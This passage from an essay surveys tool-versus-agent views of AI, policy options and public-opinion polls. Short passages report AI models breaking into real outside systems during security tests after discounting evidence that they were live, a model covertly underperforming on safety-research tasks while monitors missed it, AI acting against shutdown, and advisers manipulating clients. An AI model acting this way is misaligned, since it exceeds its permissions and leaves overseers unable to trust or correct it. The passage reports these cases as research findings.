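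*Tools want to become agents* adds an argument that doesn't depend on the market. It considers a tool whose job is to find the best plan using its owner's resources. The owner's most valuable resource may be the AI itself, so the best plan will often be to set the AI to work. The owner could rule out such plans, but would then have to accept worse ones.

The market has mostly gone the way Branwen expected. On METR's tests, the best public models now complete 27-hour tasks about half the time. *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse...* (Fortune, December 2026) reports that on 2 December OpenAI opened its personal agents, called Dots, to $20-a-month subscribers. A Dot can browse the web without being asked, send email and make purchases through the accounts its owner connects. *Aren't AIs just tools?*, on the website If Anyone Builds It, explains that companies make agents because their users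 want them.

Karnofsky was right that programmers can separate choosing an action from carrying it out, but they can also join the two. Anyone with access to a chatbot can write a short program that asks it for the next action, carries out that action, reports the result and asks again. Whether a model is a tool therefore depends largely on its setup, which a customer can change in an afternoon.

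Still, a success rate of one in two suits a tool better than an agent. A person who can check a 27-hour piece of work in an hour gains a lot even if half the attempts fail, but an agent that pays only half of someone's bills correctly isn't useful. A paper co-written by the Princeton computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan proposes measuring agents' reliability separately from their accuracy, because reliability lags (Berkman Klein Center, 2026). An agent that gets each step right 99 percent of the time, and never notices its own mistakes, will get through 100 steps without an error only 37 percent of the time. Branwen's argument about speed is weaker wherever checking the work is much quicker than doing it.

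### General ability without a general agent

In *Reframing Superintelligence* (2019), the engineer Eric Drexler accepted that AI might one day do everything people can do, but argued that this would not require a single AI that could do everything. He called his alternative Comprehensive AI Services. The AI industry already offered translation, search and image recognition, and Drexler expected the list to grow until it covered nearly every task, including developing new services. Someone who needed a new ability would ask for it, and AI services would interpret the request, ask questions, suggest designs, and build and test the result. The services would then have general intelligence as a group. The industry could also produce an AGI agent, but Drexler saw little reason to want one.

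Drexler used translation as his example of a service that could be superhuman and safe. A superb translator would need to know a lot of psychology, history and chemistry. But each job begins with one text and ends with another, and training the system for quality and efficiency gives it no reason to spend effort on anything else. Drexler therefore thought a system could know a lot about many subjects without developing broad ambitions.

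He explained recursive self-improvement in the same way. AI research consists of many separate tasks, such as designing chips, writing tests and searching for better network designs. As AI takes over more of these tasks, each advance helps produce the next, without any system rewriting its own code. Each release can be a fixed piece of software that people test before they use it.

A powerful AI adviser trained only to get good results may learn to manipulate its clients into choosing its plan. Drexler proposes training the adviser to predict how well each option would work if the client chose it, so that it gains nothing by being persuasive. He concedes that competition might still favour services whose messages people enjoy hearing.

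He also disputed that competition would force people to hand over their biggest decisions. Traders and soldiers have a strong reason to give AI tactical control because they need to react quickly. In strategy, he argued, the stakes are higher, speed matters less and people can evaluate the advice. His argument is one of the better replies to the claim that a handover is inevitable. It is weakest where people can't evaluate the advice, or where many fast tactical decisions settle the matter before the strategists meet.

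The events of 2026 support about half of Drexler's account. AI companies have automated research piece by piece, as he predicted, with very uneven results. *Research acceleration: The jagged frontier* (OpenAI, November 2026) reports that the company's agents succeeded unaided on 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to serve models. But Drexler's specialised services have not taken over, because companies find it cheaper to train one general model and sell it for translation, programming and shopping. Each job may still be bounded, but the model isn't, so the limits depend on instructions and permissions. Services can also combine into something that no longer looks like a service, as in the patchwork AGI that DeepMind's researchers describe.

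Drexler expected the AI services he described to help criminals, produce addictive products, and make it easier for somebody to build a dangerous agent.

### AI as normal technology

Narayanan and Kapoor doubt that superintelligence, as people usually imagine it, is a coherent idea. *AI as Normal Technology*, their essay published by Columbia University's Knight First Amendment Institute in April 2025, uses its title as a description of current AI, a prediction about the foreseeable future and a prescription for how to treat AI. Electricity and the internet are normal technologies too, so a normal technology can have large effects.

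Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will transform the economy over decades. A better method can affect the economy only after companies turn it into a model and then a product, users learn to work with it, and organisations and laws adapt. Each of these steps has to happen at least in part, and each has its own speed limit. Air traffic control, for example, still runs on mid-20th-century technology, though the drawbacks of the delay are well known. They therefore expect slow effects even if AI improves very quickly. In a September 2025 guide in their newsletter, AI as Normal Technology, they found it strange that disappointment with OpenAI's GPT-5 had won them new supporters, because their argument never depended on AI progress stalling.

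Adoption figures from 2026 mostly fit the prediction. Models are improving very quickly, but only about a quarter of American businesses use AI, according to Census Bureau figures in *Goldman crunches the layoff math* (Fortune, December 2026). Consumers are adopting it faster. Zuckerberg said that more than 10 million people in the United States and Canada had set up accounts with Muse, Meta's personal agent, in a month and a half (*Meta puts Muse agent at heart of AI strategy*, CNA, October 2026). But opening an account is much easier than reorganising a hospital, and 10 million people is still under 3 percent of the two countries' population.

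Narayanan and Kapoor also predict that people and organisations will stay in control, and that controlling AI will become a growing part of people's jobs. They think control without alignment "doesn't even seem particularly hard". They would put the limits outside the AI, for example by withholding a password or requiring a human signature on a contract, so that the AI can't get past them however clever its design becomes.

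The evidence on control gives Narayanan and Kapoor less support. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (September 2026) disclosed four cases in which Claude models broke into real outside systems during security tests. Staff had told the models that they were in a simulation, but a misconfiguration had connected them to the internet. A limit outside the AI works only if somebody sets it up correctly, and here a company that specialises in AI got it wrong. Narayanan and Kapoor could reasonably call this an ordinary engineering error with an ordinary fix. But Anthropic also found that the models had discounted evidence that their surroundings were real, and a better-aligned model would have stopped when it noticed that evidence.

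Their position on recursive self-improvement has also become more cautious. The 2025 guide claimed that their framework would hold even if AI began to improve itself, because the obstacles to deploying AI lie outside it. In *What will be left for us to work on?*, Narayanan (2026) told a machine learning conference in July that the framework was correct "unless and until" a discontinuity, such as recursive self-improvement, made the future look very different from the past. He said he wasn't losing sleep over it, and that no laboratory milestone would suddenly put everyone out of work. The qualification is sensible, but self-improvement is the case that most worries his opponents. The AI Futures Project's reply, *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology*, disputes that AI will diffuse slowly, that its progress has speed limits, and that control is adequate without alignment.

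The case for picturing AI as a tool doesn't depend entirely on AI's limits, because people can also choose what to build. *Steering AI Beyond Automation* (Unger and Narayanan, 2026) objects to the assumption that AI has an internal logic that leads to replacing workers. It calls for more research on AI that makes teams of people more capable, and blames the neglect of such research partly on economic incentives and partly on the culture of computer science. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher, makes a similar point from experience in the interview *Should AGI Really Be the Goal of Artificial Intelligence Research?* (Hendrix, 2025). She once worked for a company that made assistive technology, where the goal was to help people and AGI was irrelevant. She and her co-authors argue that talk of AGI creates an "illusion of consensus", which pushes other goals aside before anybody has debated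 them.

### AGI is possible and nobody should build it

Anthony Aguirre, a physicist who co-founded the Future of Life Institute, thinks companies could build AGI soon and wants governments to stop them. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he treats AGI as the combination of high autonomy, high generality and high intelligence. A system with only one or two of these can be an excellent tool. AlphaFold is very good at predicting the shapes of proteins, but it does only that and takes no actions in the world. A driverless car acts by itself but only drives.

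In the chapter *What happens if we build AGI on our current path?*, Aguirre argues that AGI would be dangerous whether or not it obeyed its owners. Nobody would be in control if it didn't obey, and every other power would see its owners as a mortal threat if it did. He lists four ways the race could end. Governments could stop it, one side could win and stop the others, the racers could destroy one another's ability to continue, or several could reach superintelligence at about the same time. He thinks the second would probably turn into the third, because rivals wouldn't wait to be defeated.

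This objection to a single benevolent AGI is unusual because it would apply even if the builders had succeeded completely. An outsider who couldn't verify the AGI's benevolence would have the same reason to attack it. But Aguirre is too confident about the result. The Soviet Union faced an American nuclear monopoly for four years and built its own bomb instead of attacking.

Aguirre agrees with Branwen that competition pushes people to delegate. He imagines a chief executive with an AGI adviser, competing against rivals who all have one too. The advice keeps turning out to be good, and eventually the executive's job is to click "yes, go ahead". Branwen concluded that tools are unstable, and Aguirre concludes that only law can keep them as tools. Both could be right, and if they are, a company's promise to sell only tools won't be worth much by itself.

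When Aguirre proposed his limit, nobody had crossed it. The personal agents now on sale handle almost any subject and act without instructions, and the best models can do some work that takes an expert more than a day. Whether they are intelligent enough to count as AGI depends on where he sets the threshold, but they are much closer to combining generality, autonomy and intelligence than anything sold in 2024. Enforcing his limit might now mean taking features away from millions of paying customers.

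### An AI that only explains

In a February 2025 paper, Yoshua Bengio and colleagues warned against building superintelligent agents and proposed a "Scientist AI" that would have no goals in the world. One part would generate theories that explain the data and estimate how probable each is, and another would use the theories to answer questions. Developers would not train it to imitate or please people. It would treat a sentence in its data as evidence that somebody wrote it, not as a true statement.

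Keeping several theories matters for safety. Suppose a system assigns 90 percent probability to a theory under which a new chemical has a 0.1 percent chance of causing a disaster, and 10 percent to a theory under which the chance is 50 percent. The system would report a risk of 0.1 percent if it used only the more likely theory, but about 5 percent if it weighted both by their probabilities. Most people would want to know about the higher figure before proceeding.

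Bengio and colleagues suggest using the system to help scientists, to study how to build safer AI, and to act as a guardrail for other companies' agents. The guardrail would estimate the chance that a proposed action causes harm, and block it if the chance was above a threshold. Their plan suits 2026 better than Karnofsky's because it assumes that agents exist. The threshold would need to be set carefully, though. If agents take a million actions a day, each with just under a one in 10,000 chance of causing harm, a guardrail with that threshold could let through about 100 harmful actions a day.

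A guardrail may also miss harm that comes from doing too little. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (November 2026) that its GPT-6 Astra model completed about 10 percent of the graded items when researchers presented coding tasks as safety research, and about 16 percent when they presented matched tasks as capabilities research. OpenAI's monitors mostly missed the underperformance. A system that judged each action separately would probably miss it too, since no single action was harmful.

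Somebody could also turn the Scientist AI into an agent, as they could any other model, by repeatedly asking it which action was most likely to achieve a goal and then taking that action. Even a system that only predicts can change the world if enough people act on its predictions. Branwen points out that navigation apps can make an area's traffic worse by sending too many drivers down the same side streets.

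### The policies this picture favours

| Version | Who controls AI | Who builds it | Main rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Karnofsky | The user | Any careful developer | Security measures against unsafe agents |
| Drexler | Clients, with AI help | Many developers of services | Testing and oversight suited to each task |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | The people and organisations that deploy it | Ordinary companies | Ordinary law, and preparation for accidents and misuse |
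| Aguirre | People, as long as nobody builds AGI | Companies, below a legal ceiling | No system that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent |
| Bengio and colleagues | People, with an AI that screens agents | Researchers who avoid building agents | Independent checks on what agents do |

The word "tool" can justify very different laws. If Narayanan and Kapoor are right, governments mostly need to improve the rules they already have. Aguirre's version of tool AI would require something close to the bans that other campaigners want for superintelligence.

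Picturing AI as a tool leads most directly to rules by use and sector. Under those rules, a hospital that uses AI answers to the health regulator, and a bank answers to the financial regulator. A review on Jotwell, which covers legal scholarship, takes Narayanan and Kapoor's phrase to mean that society can control AI "through normal order". This is harder with a personal agent, which might book a doctor's appointment, pay the bill and email its owner's employer within a minute. Three regulators would each see only one of those actions, so somebody would also have to monitor everything the agent did.

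Narayanan and Kapoor oppose licences for powerful models. In a 2026 essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, they call government action extraordinary to the extent that it restricts people before any harm has occurred, burdens companies for what other people might do, or bypasses the normal lawmaking process. Inspectors can limit nuclear weapons because enriched uranium is hard to get, but rivals can match a leading AI model within months. They also describe how the American government tried to restrict encryption software in the 1990s and put a programmer under criminal investigation. The restrictions collapsed, and encryption made online banking possible.

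Encryption is a favourable example, because publishing it didn't help anyone make a pathogen. Narayanan and Kapoor concede that slow adoption gives no protection against attackers, who don't have to wait for an organisation to reorganise. They rely instead on resilience measures such as screening orders for synthetic DNA and paying people who report security flaws in school and power grid systems. They also admit that the American government has been bad at this kind of patient work. If that continues, the few months that a licence might gain would matter more than they allow.

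Product liability suits AI that is seen as a tool, because a manufacturer can't shift the blame onto a tool. Suppose an agent costs its owner $240 a year. If it makes a $500 mistake once in every 100 years of customer use, damages cost the company $5 per customer per year, which it can easily afford. If it causes a $50 million disaster once in every 100,000 years of use, damages cost $500 per customer per year, more than twice the price. The company would then have a reason to make the agent ask before doing anything that could lead to such a disaster. Liability would push companies back towards tools in the cases where autonomy is most dangerous, and lawmakers wouldn't have to define an agent first. Aguirre would go further and make developers strictly liable, meaning liable even without negligence, for systems that combine his three properties, with lighter rules for systems that lack one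 of them.

Limits on the combination itself would be harder to write. A regulator could reduce generality by confining a system to one field, or reduce intelligence by capping the computing power that goes into it, as Aguirre also proposes. Autonomy looks like the easiest of the three to limit, but the rule would have to bind the people who deploy a model as well as its developer, because a customer can restore autonomy with a short program.

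A rule requiring an agent to ask permission also works only if the agent rarely asks. A law might require approval for large payments, messages sent in the owner's name and anything the owner can't undo. If the agent asked 40 times a day, most owners would soon approve requests without reading them.

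## What do the public and researchers expect and want?

Most Americans expect companies to build superintelligence, but most don't want them to under current conditions. Few people in any country want an AI to make decisions for them. The polls below didn't cover whether people would rather have one AI or many, so they can't show how many people picture a single AI.

### What people expect

*Opinions on Advanced AI Development* (2025), by the public affairs firm Bryson Gillette, reports a survey of 2,000 American adults conducted between 29 September and 5 October 2025. Respondents read descriptions of "expert-level AI", meaning autonomous systems that match skilled human experts on a wide range of tasks, and "superhuman AI", which would far exceed the best people at virtually all cognitive tasks. Of those surveyed, 75 percent thought that somebody would develop expert-level AI, and 67 percent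 thought the same of superhuman AI. The survey was published by the Future of Life Institute, which campaigns for a ban on superintelligence. The Institute's *The U.S. Public Wants Regulation (or Prohibition) of Expert‑Level and Superhuman AI* (2025) reports that 49 percent expected expert-level AI within two years, and the same share expected superhuman AI within five.

Few respondents expected superhuman AI to follow expert-level AI quickly, although they had just read that, according to many researchers, it could do so within months or even weeks. The case for a single winning AI rests largely on rapid self-improvement. Most Americans therefore seem to accept that superintelligence is coming, but not the premise that would give the first one a decisive advantage.

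Half of the respondents also thought companies would develop expert-level AI with minimal safeguards. The public therefore expects a future that it doesn't call good, as does the AI industry, according to Dean Ball of OpenAI.

Surveys of researchers are hard to compare with surveys of the public. Salvaggio (2025), in *Most Researchers Do Not Believe AGI Is Imminent*, cites a survey of 475 AI researchers by the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, the field's main scientific society. In it, 76 percent thought that "scaling up current AI approaches" was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. Salvaggio treats this as evidence that they think AGI is far off, but a researcher could expect AGI soon and also think it will require a new idea. Models have also improved a lot since early 2025, so the same people might answer differently now.

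An older survey shows how much researchers' forecasts can depend on the question. In autumn 2023, the research group AI Impacts surveyed 2,778 people who had published at leading AI conferences. It asked some when machines would be able to do every *task* better and more cheaply than human workers, and asked others the same about every *occupation*. The combined forecasts gave a 50 percent chance by 2047 for tasks and by 2116 for occupations. Occupations are made up of tasks, so the two dates ought to be close together, but they were 69 years apart.

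### What people want

In the 2025 survey, 64 percent of Americans opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions. Transformer's *Meghan Markle, Steve Bannon and Pope’s AI advisor call for superintelligence ban* reported that 30 percent of adults thought nobody should ever develop it, while the other 34 percent would allow it only after confirmation that people could control it and make it safe. Only 5 percent wanted it as quickly as possible.

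Max Tegmark, the president of the Future of Life Institute, stretched that last figure into "95% of Americans don't want a race to superintelligence". Another 11 percent were content for companies to develop superhuman AI through their normal business processes, which may well involve racing competitors. A further 16 percent were ambiguous, and a few weren't sure.

Respondents could support several policies, and many did. Seventy-three percent supported slow, heavily regulated development, and 64 percent supported an immediate pause until somebody proves that advanced AI is safe. Regulating AI like software was more popular than the pause, so at least 28 percent of respondents supported both. Those two policies are hard to reconcile, because companies release most software without asking permission. Some respondents probably agreed with any policy that sounded responsible.

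In a Bryson Gillette survey, people who scored higher on a 16-item quiz about what AI can already do were more likely to support caution. Among high scorers, 72 percent opposed developing superhuman AI under current conditions, compared with 49 percent of low scorers. But the quiz gave credit for knowing that AI can already deceive people and act to prevent its own shutdown, so people who worried about AI had an advantage. People who described themselves as knowledgeable were less cautious, with 46 percent supporting unrestricted development, as did 52 percent of people who work in AI.

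A year later, the same firm polled 1,000 registered voters and found that 58 percent opposed companies building superintelligent AI and 61 percent thought people would keep little or no control over it (Mousicos, 2026, *Superintelligent AI Could Impact How US Citizens Vote Next Week*). The fall from 64 to 58 percent doesn't mean that opposition has weakened, because the earlier poll let people answer "only once it is safe" and covered all adults, not just voters.

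Poll results also depend a lot on how many choices respondents are given. Quinnipiac University's *The Age Of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a poll released on 30 September, offered four options for the pace of AI development in the United States. Thirty percent of Americans wanted companies to stop developing powerful systems until somebody could evaluate their safety, and 47 percent wanted them to slow down. CBS News' *Will AI harm humans?*, published the same month, also reported that Americans want to slow AI but not stop it. Yet 58 percent of respondents in another poll said they would push a button to stop AI from advancing. A person who wants AI to slow down may well push the button if the only other choice is to leave AI alone.

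Worry about the pace of AI development has probably grown, but by less than the raw figures suggest. *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026) reports that in late September 2026, 64 percent of 2,140 adults thought the pace too fast, 25 percent about right and 8 percent too slow. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* describes an older wave of the Sentience Institute's survey on AI, in which 30 percent thought the pace was fine, 2.5 percent thought it too slow and 19 percent were uncertain, leaving about 49 percent who thought it too fast. Among people who gave an opinion, the share who thought it too fast was about 60 percent in the older survey and 66 percent in the newer one. Most of the 15-point rise in the raw figures comes from having fewer undecided people.

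*Building an unpopular world* (Teslo, 2026) reports the results of the button poll, in which the polling firm Blue Rose Research asked just over 2,000 Americans about the futures that AI companies describe as success. In the poll, 65 percent opposed a world without work and only 20 percent welcomed it. Seventy-two percent opposed legal rights for AI, 59 percent rejected living in a world run by superintelligent AI, and 45 percent wanted no superintelligent AI agents to exist.

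Teslo concludes that Americans are rejecting "AI gone right" as well as the disasters. This is plausible for the answers about work, since a person can dislike idleness even if the AI is kind. It is less certain for the answers about a world run by superintelligent AI. Most voters doubt that people could control such an AI, so many respondents may have pictured a bad ruler even if the pollster meant a good one. Some benefits of AI are also popular. In the 2025 survey, 67 percent thought that solving all major scientific challenges was a good reason to develop superhuman AI, and 66 percent said the same of creating abundance.

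If machines did nearly all the paid work, people would also care who owned the machines. Blue Rose asked 12,000 Americans about that scenario, and Ramamurti reports in *How Americans Feel About a World Without Paid Work* that they wanted the gains shared broadly and equally. This is close to the AI companies' promise that everyone will benefit, so the public seems to like the companies' stated goal more than their plan for reaching it.

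Experts are usually more hopeful about AI than the public. The Pew Research Center reported in April 2025 that 56 percent of the AI experts it surveyed expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next 20 years, compared with 17 percent of adults. In July 2025, Elon University asked 1,005 adults questions it had earlier put to several hundred experts. The public was considerably more negative about AI's effects on people's curiosity, creativity and decision-making, and more likely to answer "don't know". But hope for AI doesn't always mean support for pursuing AGI. Of the researchers whom Salvaggio cites, 77 percent preferred to design systems with an acceptable balance of risk and benefit "over the direct pursuit of AGI".

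### Do stories of catastrophe crowd out other worries?

Critics say that both hopeful and frightening stories about superintelligence distract people from the harm AI does now. Emma Hoes and Fabrizio Gilardi tested this in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (2025). In three experiments, they showed 10,800 participants news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic risk, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, and then measured what worried them.

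The catastrophic headlines made people more worried about catastrophe but no less worried about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation. In every condition, people worried more about the immediate harms than about catastrophe. This is good evidence against the idea that people have a fixed amount of attention, at least for individual readers over a few minutes. A parliament's attention is more limited, since an hour spent on one bill can't be spent on another, and the experiments can't show how legislators divide their time.

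A September 2026 Quinnipiac University poll found a similar pattern. In it, 73 percent of Americans said they were concerned that future AI systems could threaten human survival. But when asked which concerned them more, 52 percent chose people using AI to harm humanity, and 33 percent chose autonomous AI agents doing harm. The idea of a single benevolent AGI focuses on the AI's own values, so it addresses the concern that fewer people chose.

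### Whom people trust

When Bryson Gillette asked who should decide whether and how to develop advanced AI, Americans ranked international scientific organisations, national regulators and independent scientific organisations highest, and technology companies fourth. People with low quiz scores ranked the companies first. In Quinnipiac's September poll, 74 percent had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies. The public would probably have opposed Altman's 2015 plan for five people from the technology industry to govern AGI.

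People want the government to do more to regulate AI but don't trust it to do so well. The Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports that 68 percent of 1,320 adults surveyed in June and July thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Fox News' *Blue-collar jobs among those least threatened by artificial intelligence*, 63 percent of voters lacked faith in the federal government's ability to regulate AI properly. When asked which party would handle AI better, 39 percent of Labow's respondents said they could trust neither, a larger share than chose either party. Someone with these views might well want an international body, or might give up on human institutions and prefer a machine.

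Some polls seem to show that people trust AI chatbots more than politicians. According to the *2025 Global Dialogues Index* from the Collective Intelligence Project, a nonprofit that has questioned more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, 58 percent of people trust AI chatbots more than their elected representatives. Project Liberty's *Who do you trust more* (2025) reports the finding differently, with 58 percent trusting their chatbot to act in their best interests and 28 percent trusting elected officials to do so. Tech and Social Cohesion's *More people trust chatbots than elected leaders* describes the gap as "thirty percent more people", which should be 30 percentage points, or about twice as many people.

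The newsletter's version is probably the original result, and it doesn't imply the headline. If 58 percent trust their chatbot and 28 percent trust their officials, the share that trusts *only* the chatbot could be anywhere from 30 percent, if everyone who trusts officials also trusts the chatbot, to 58 percent, if no one trusts both. Finding the exact figure would require the individual answers.

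In the Collective Intelligence Project's *A global snapshot of trust and AI*, which covers survey rounds held between March and August 2025, people trusted chatbots to act in their best interests but didn't trust AI companies to do what is right. They trusted only family doctors and public research institutions more than their chatbot. Part of the gap between chatbots and companies may come from the wording, since doing what is right is a higher standard than serving a customer. But it makes little sense to trust a chatbot and not the company that can change it at will.

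Opinion on AI varies a lot between countries. In Pew's 2025 survey of 25 countries, 50 percent of Americans were more concerned than excited about the growing use of AI in daily life, compared with 16 percent of South Koreans. That fits Jasanoff and Kim's finding that South Koreans linked nuclear power with national development, while Americans linked it with danger. But the match is limited evidence about attitudes to AGI, because Pew asked about AI in daily life, and people can be relaxed about shopping assistants and frightened of superintelligence.

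### Letting AI decide

In the ninth round of Global Dialogues, the Collective Intelligence Project asked 1,103 people in 69 countries how they would most like their communities to make decisions. An AI that decides on their behalf was the choice of 3.7 percent, while 49.7 percent chose an AI that helps them understand the issues while they decide. Only 8.4 percent wanted a human to decide on their behalf, so part of the apparent resistance to AI is a dislike of having anyone else decide.

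In the same round, 36.6 percent agreed that AI could make better decisions on their behalf than their elected representatives, ten times the share who wanted an AI to decide. People evidently distinguish between being good at deciding and having the right to decide. Even assuming that AI decides more accurately than people, 70.6 percent said it should never set a criminal sentence, and 65.8 percent said it should never decide the rules everyone lives under. In every demographic group, at least 45 percent agreed that people should decide because they are the ones who live with the result.

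These answers go against the argument that it is irrational to refuse to let a better decision-maker decide. Respondents accepted the premise about accuracy, at least for the sake of the question, and still refused. The sample leans towards people who might be expected to like AI, since the project recruited online and two-thirds of participants were under 35. The project says the survey isn't nationally representative.

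Medicine is a harder case for people who want to keep humans involved, because everyone wants the same result. Quinnipiac University's *The Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports an earlier telephone poll, from March, of 1,397 American adults. When asked whom they would rely on to read a medical scan if an AI were *proven* more accurate than a human, 81 percent wanted both, 14 percent wanted only the human and 3 percent wanted only the AI. Wanting both is reasonable if the doctor catches the AI's mistakes, but less so if the doctor mostly overrules the AI when it is right. The question didn't specify which would happen. In the same poll, 80 percent said they would not work for an AI supervisor that assigned their tasks and schedules.

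The highest support for rule by AI comes from a poll of 1,496 likely voters under 40, held from 31 October to 2 November 2025. Rasmussen Reports' *41% of Young Voters Would Give Artificial Intelligence Government Power* names the Heartland Institute, a free-market think tank, as its sponsor. The full wording is in Rasmussen Reports' *Toplines* (2025):

| Power that "an advanced AI system" would have | Support | Oppose | Not sure |
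|---|---|---|---|
| Most public policy decisions, instead of most human lawmakers | 41% | 49% | 10% |
| Deciding the rights of individuals and families | 36% | 56% | 9% |
| Control of all the world's largest militaries, to reduce deaths in war | 35% | 56% | 9% |

The last of these is close to Bostrom's singleton, because one AI would have the force to stop any rival. A third of young voters said yes, which is remarkable even for a poll with leading questions. Each question began with a complaint, such as that many Americans are unhappy with government officials or that wars continue to rage, and offered the AI as the remedy. None of the questions covered the risk that the AI would fail, who would build it, or whether anyone could take the power back.

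Support was much lower when Quinnipiac asked about a smaller military role for AI than controlling every army. In March 2026, 69 percent of Americans born between 1997 and 2008 opposed the military using AI to select targets, and 24 percent supported it. Rasmussen's sample also included voters in their thirties, which explains some of the difference. Most of it probably comes from the promise of fewer deaths, which makes an AI that controls every army sound more peaceful than one that selects targets.

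Other surveys suggest that support for AI as a ruler has long been a minority view outside the United States too. *Would AI be better at governing than politicians?* (Bischof, 2019) describes a 2019 survey in which a quarter of the Europeans surveyed preferred AI to politicians for policy decisions. *Is it ok for politicians to use AI?* reports on newer surveys in Britain and Japan, where people accepted members of parliament using AI as a tool but strongly resisted handing democratic decisions to machines.

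Teslo guesses that 30 to 40 percent of people who work on AI safety support some form of handover. If that is roughly right, their views differ greatly from the public's. Williams adds that support for a handover is mainstream among effective altruists, who have a lot of influence in AI safety and at Anthropic. However, nobody has put the same question to both AI researchers and the public, so the size of the gap is unknown. Teslo's figure covers people who think a handover may be the best available outcome, and someone could think that and still pick "I decide, with an AI's help" for the town budget.

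People may also let AI influence decisions without supporting the idea. Ten percent of Labow's respondents had used or planned to use AI to decide whom to vote for in the 2026 midterm elections.

### One AI or many?

*What does the public think about AI*, a review of opinion research, covers surveys, citizens' panels, media analysis and studies of sociotechnical imaginaries. Studies of imaginaries ask what future people have in mind, while polls usually supply the future and ask whether people like it. The supplied words differ from poll to poll:

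| Poll | Words for the AI | Number of AIs the words suggest |
|---|---|---|
| Annenberg Public Policy Center | "artificial intelligence (AI)" | None in particular |
| Bryson Gillette | "AI systems", which several named companies are building | Several |
| Rasmussen Reports | "an advanced AI system" | One |
| Project Liberty, on Global Dialogues | "your AI chatbot" | One for each person |
| Quinnipiac University | "autonomous AI agents" | Many |

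Rasmussen's poll asked only about a single AI, so the 41 percent who supported it should not be counted as believers in the single-AI picture.

People's answers about AI are also fairly unstable, even on familiar subjects. Annenberg interviewed 1,241 people twice, about four months apart. The correlation between their two answers about AI's effect on the country was 0.64, where 1 would mean that people kept exactly the same order from most hopeful to most worried. Opinions about how many superintelligences there should be are probably less stable, because most people have never considered the question. In an experiment in Cincinnati in the late 1970s, about a third of people gave an opinion on a "Public Affairs Act" that the researchers had made up. Surveys that ask whether there should be one AI or many therefore need to make it easy to answer "I haven't thought about it".

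It should also keep the number of AIs apart from the amount of power they have. A draft might run as follows.

*Suppose that AI becomes better than people at almost all intellectual work. Which would you prefer?*

- *One AI system that serves the whole world*
- *Many AI systems, with different owners, that compete and check one another*
- *No AI of this kind*
- *I have no preference, or I haven't thought about it*

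*Whoever builds it, who should have the final say on major decisions, such as laws and wars?*

- *People, on all of them*
- *People on most of them, and AI on some*
- *AI, on most or all of them*
- *I'm not sure*

The pollster would shuffle the first three options of the opening question, then ask it again as "Which do you think is most likely?" to separate what people hope for from what they expect. Someone who holds the single-AI picture would choose one AI that serves the world, and their second answer would show whether they also want a handover. Someone who holds the tool picture would leave the final say on everything with people, however many AIs there are.

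A random half of the respondents should also read that independent experts agree the AI is safe and wants what is good for people. If support for giving AI the final say is much higher in that half, people oppose it mostly out of distrust, and better evidence of safety might change their minds. If support is about the same in both halves, people object to being ruled by an AI at all. Alexander's case for handover assumes people would know the AI was aligned, so only the answers from the half told it is safe would bear on his case directly.

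A cheaper test would reuse Rasmussen's question and change only the number of AI systems. Half of the sample would read "an advanced AI system" and the other half "several advanced AI systems that check one another". To reliably detect a five-point difference, such as 41 percent against 36, a pollster would need about 1,500 people for each version, or twice as many in total as Rasmussen interviewed.

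## Have these pictures changed what governments do?

No government has adopted a measure that would build one benevolent AI or put an AI in charge of a country. But ideas about AGI may still have affected smaller decisions, such as which companies governments regulate, what they count as a risk and what they spend money on. A familiar phrase in a law isn't enough to show this. It is fair to credit a picture with some influence on a measure if four things are true:

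1. The picture came before the measure.
2. Its wording or its assumptions appear in the measure.
3. Identifiable people carried it to the officials who wrote the measure.
4. Interests and events alone don't explain the result.

Shared wording is weak evidence of influence when almost everybody uses the same words. To illustrate with invented numbers, suppose a researcher is 50 percent sure that the idea of a race to AGI influenced a national AI strategy, and then finds the word "race" in it. If 90 percent of influenced strategies would contain the word, but so would 80 percent of the others, the researcher should now be only 53 percent sure. A paper trail is much stronger evidence. Suppose the researcher instead finds a memo from an AGI enthusiast and a draft that changed to match it. If such trails turn up for 20 percent of influenced strategies and 1 percent of the others, the researcher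 should go from 50 to 95 percent sure. Finding no trail should lower the figure only to about 45 percent, because most influenced strategies would not have one.

A government can also adopt a term without adopting the idea behind it. On 29 September 2026 President Trump signed an order to replace "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence" in official use, as the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Inaugurates The Era of Super Intelligence* (2026) confirms. The new term will therefore be common in new federal documents. But Görgen (2026), in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*, points out that the order defines super intelligence exactly as the law already defined AI, so the term probably covers even a spam filter. Trump's science adviser had 60 days to draft a new legal definition, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Trump orders US agencies to call AI ‘super intelligence’*.

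Giella (2026) reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* that Trump's reasons for the new name were that "it's not artificial, it's super" and that people were already using it. The word "superintelligence" probably came from the AI industry, which had used it for years, but the order doesn't assume a machine that is smarter than everyone.

### What scholars have found

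Scholars have mostly studied what governments and campaigners write about AI, and have rarely traced how one affects the other. *Talking AI into Being* (Bareis and Katzenbach, 2022) compares AI policy documents from China, the United States, France and Germany. All four governments presented AI as inevitable and disruptive, placed it in a long history of technological progress, and concluded that such an uncertain future required state leadership. Their hopes for AI differed, along with their cultures, politics and economies. Bareis and Katzenbach argue that once a government has funded its vision, the vision becomes hard to abandon, because investments have to pay off and leaders have to keep their promises.

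The four strategies are official documents with budgets attached, so the study is good evidence of what governments publicly claim, but not of where they got their ideas. The strategies could sound alike because officials read one another's, or because any national strategy would present its subject as important. A comparison of texts also can't confirm the lock-in, which is a prediction about later spending.

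*Pluralistic sociotechnical imaginaries in Artificial Intelligence (AI) law* (Bakiner, 2023) analysed 302 responses to the European Union's draft AI Act. The respondents disagreed about what AI is and how it relates to society, how far law can steer technology, and how much lawmakers should intervene in technical debates. Different kinds of organisation described the problems differently, and many disagreed with the lawmakers.

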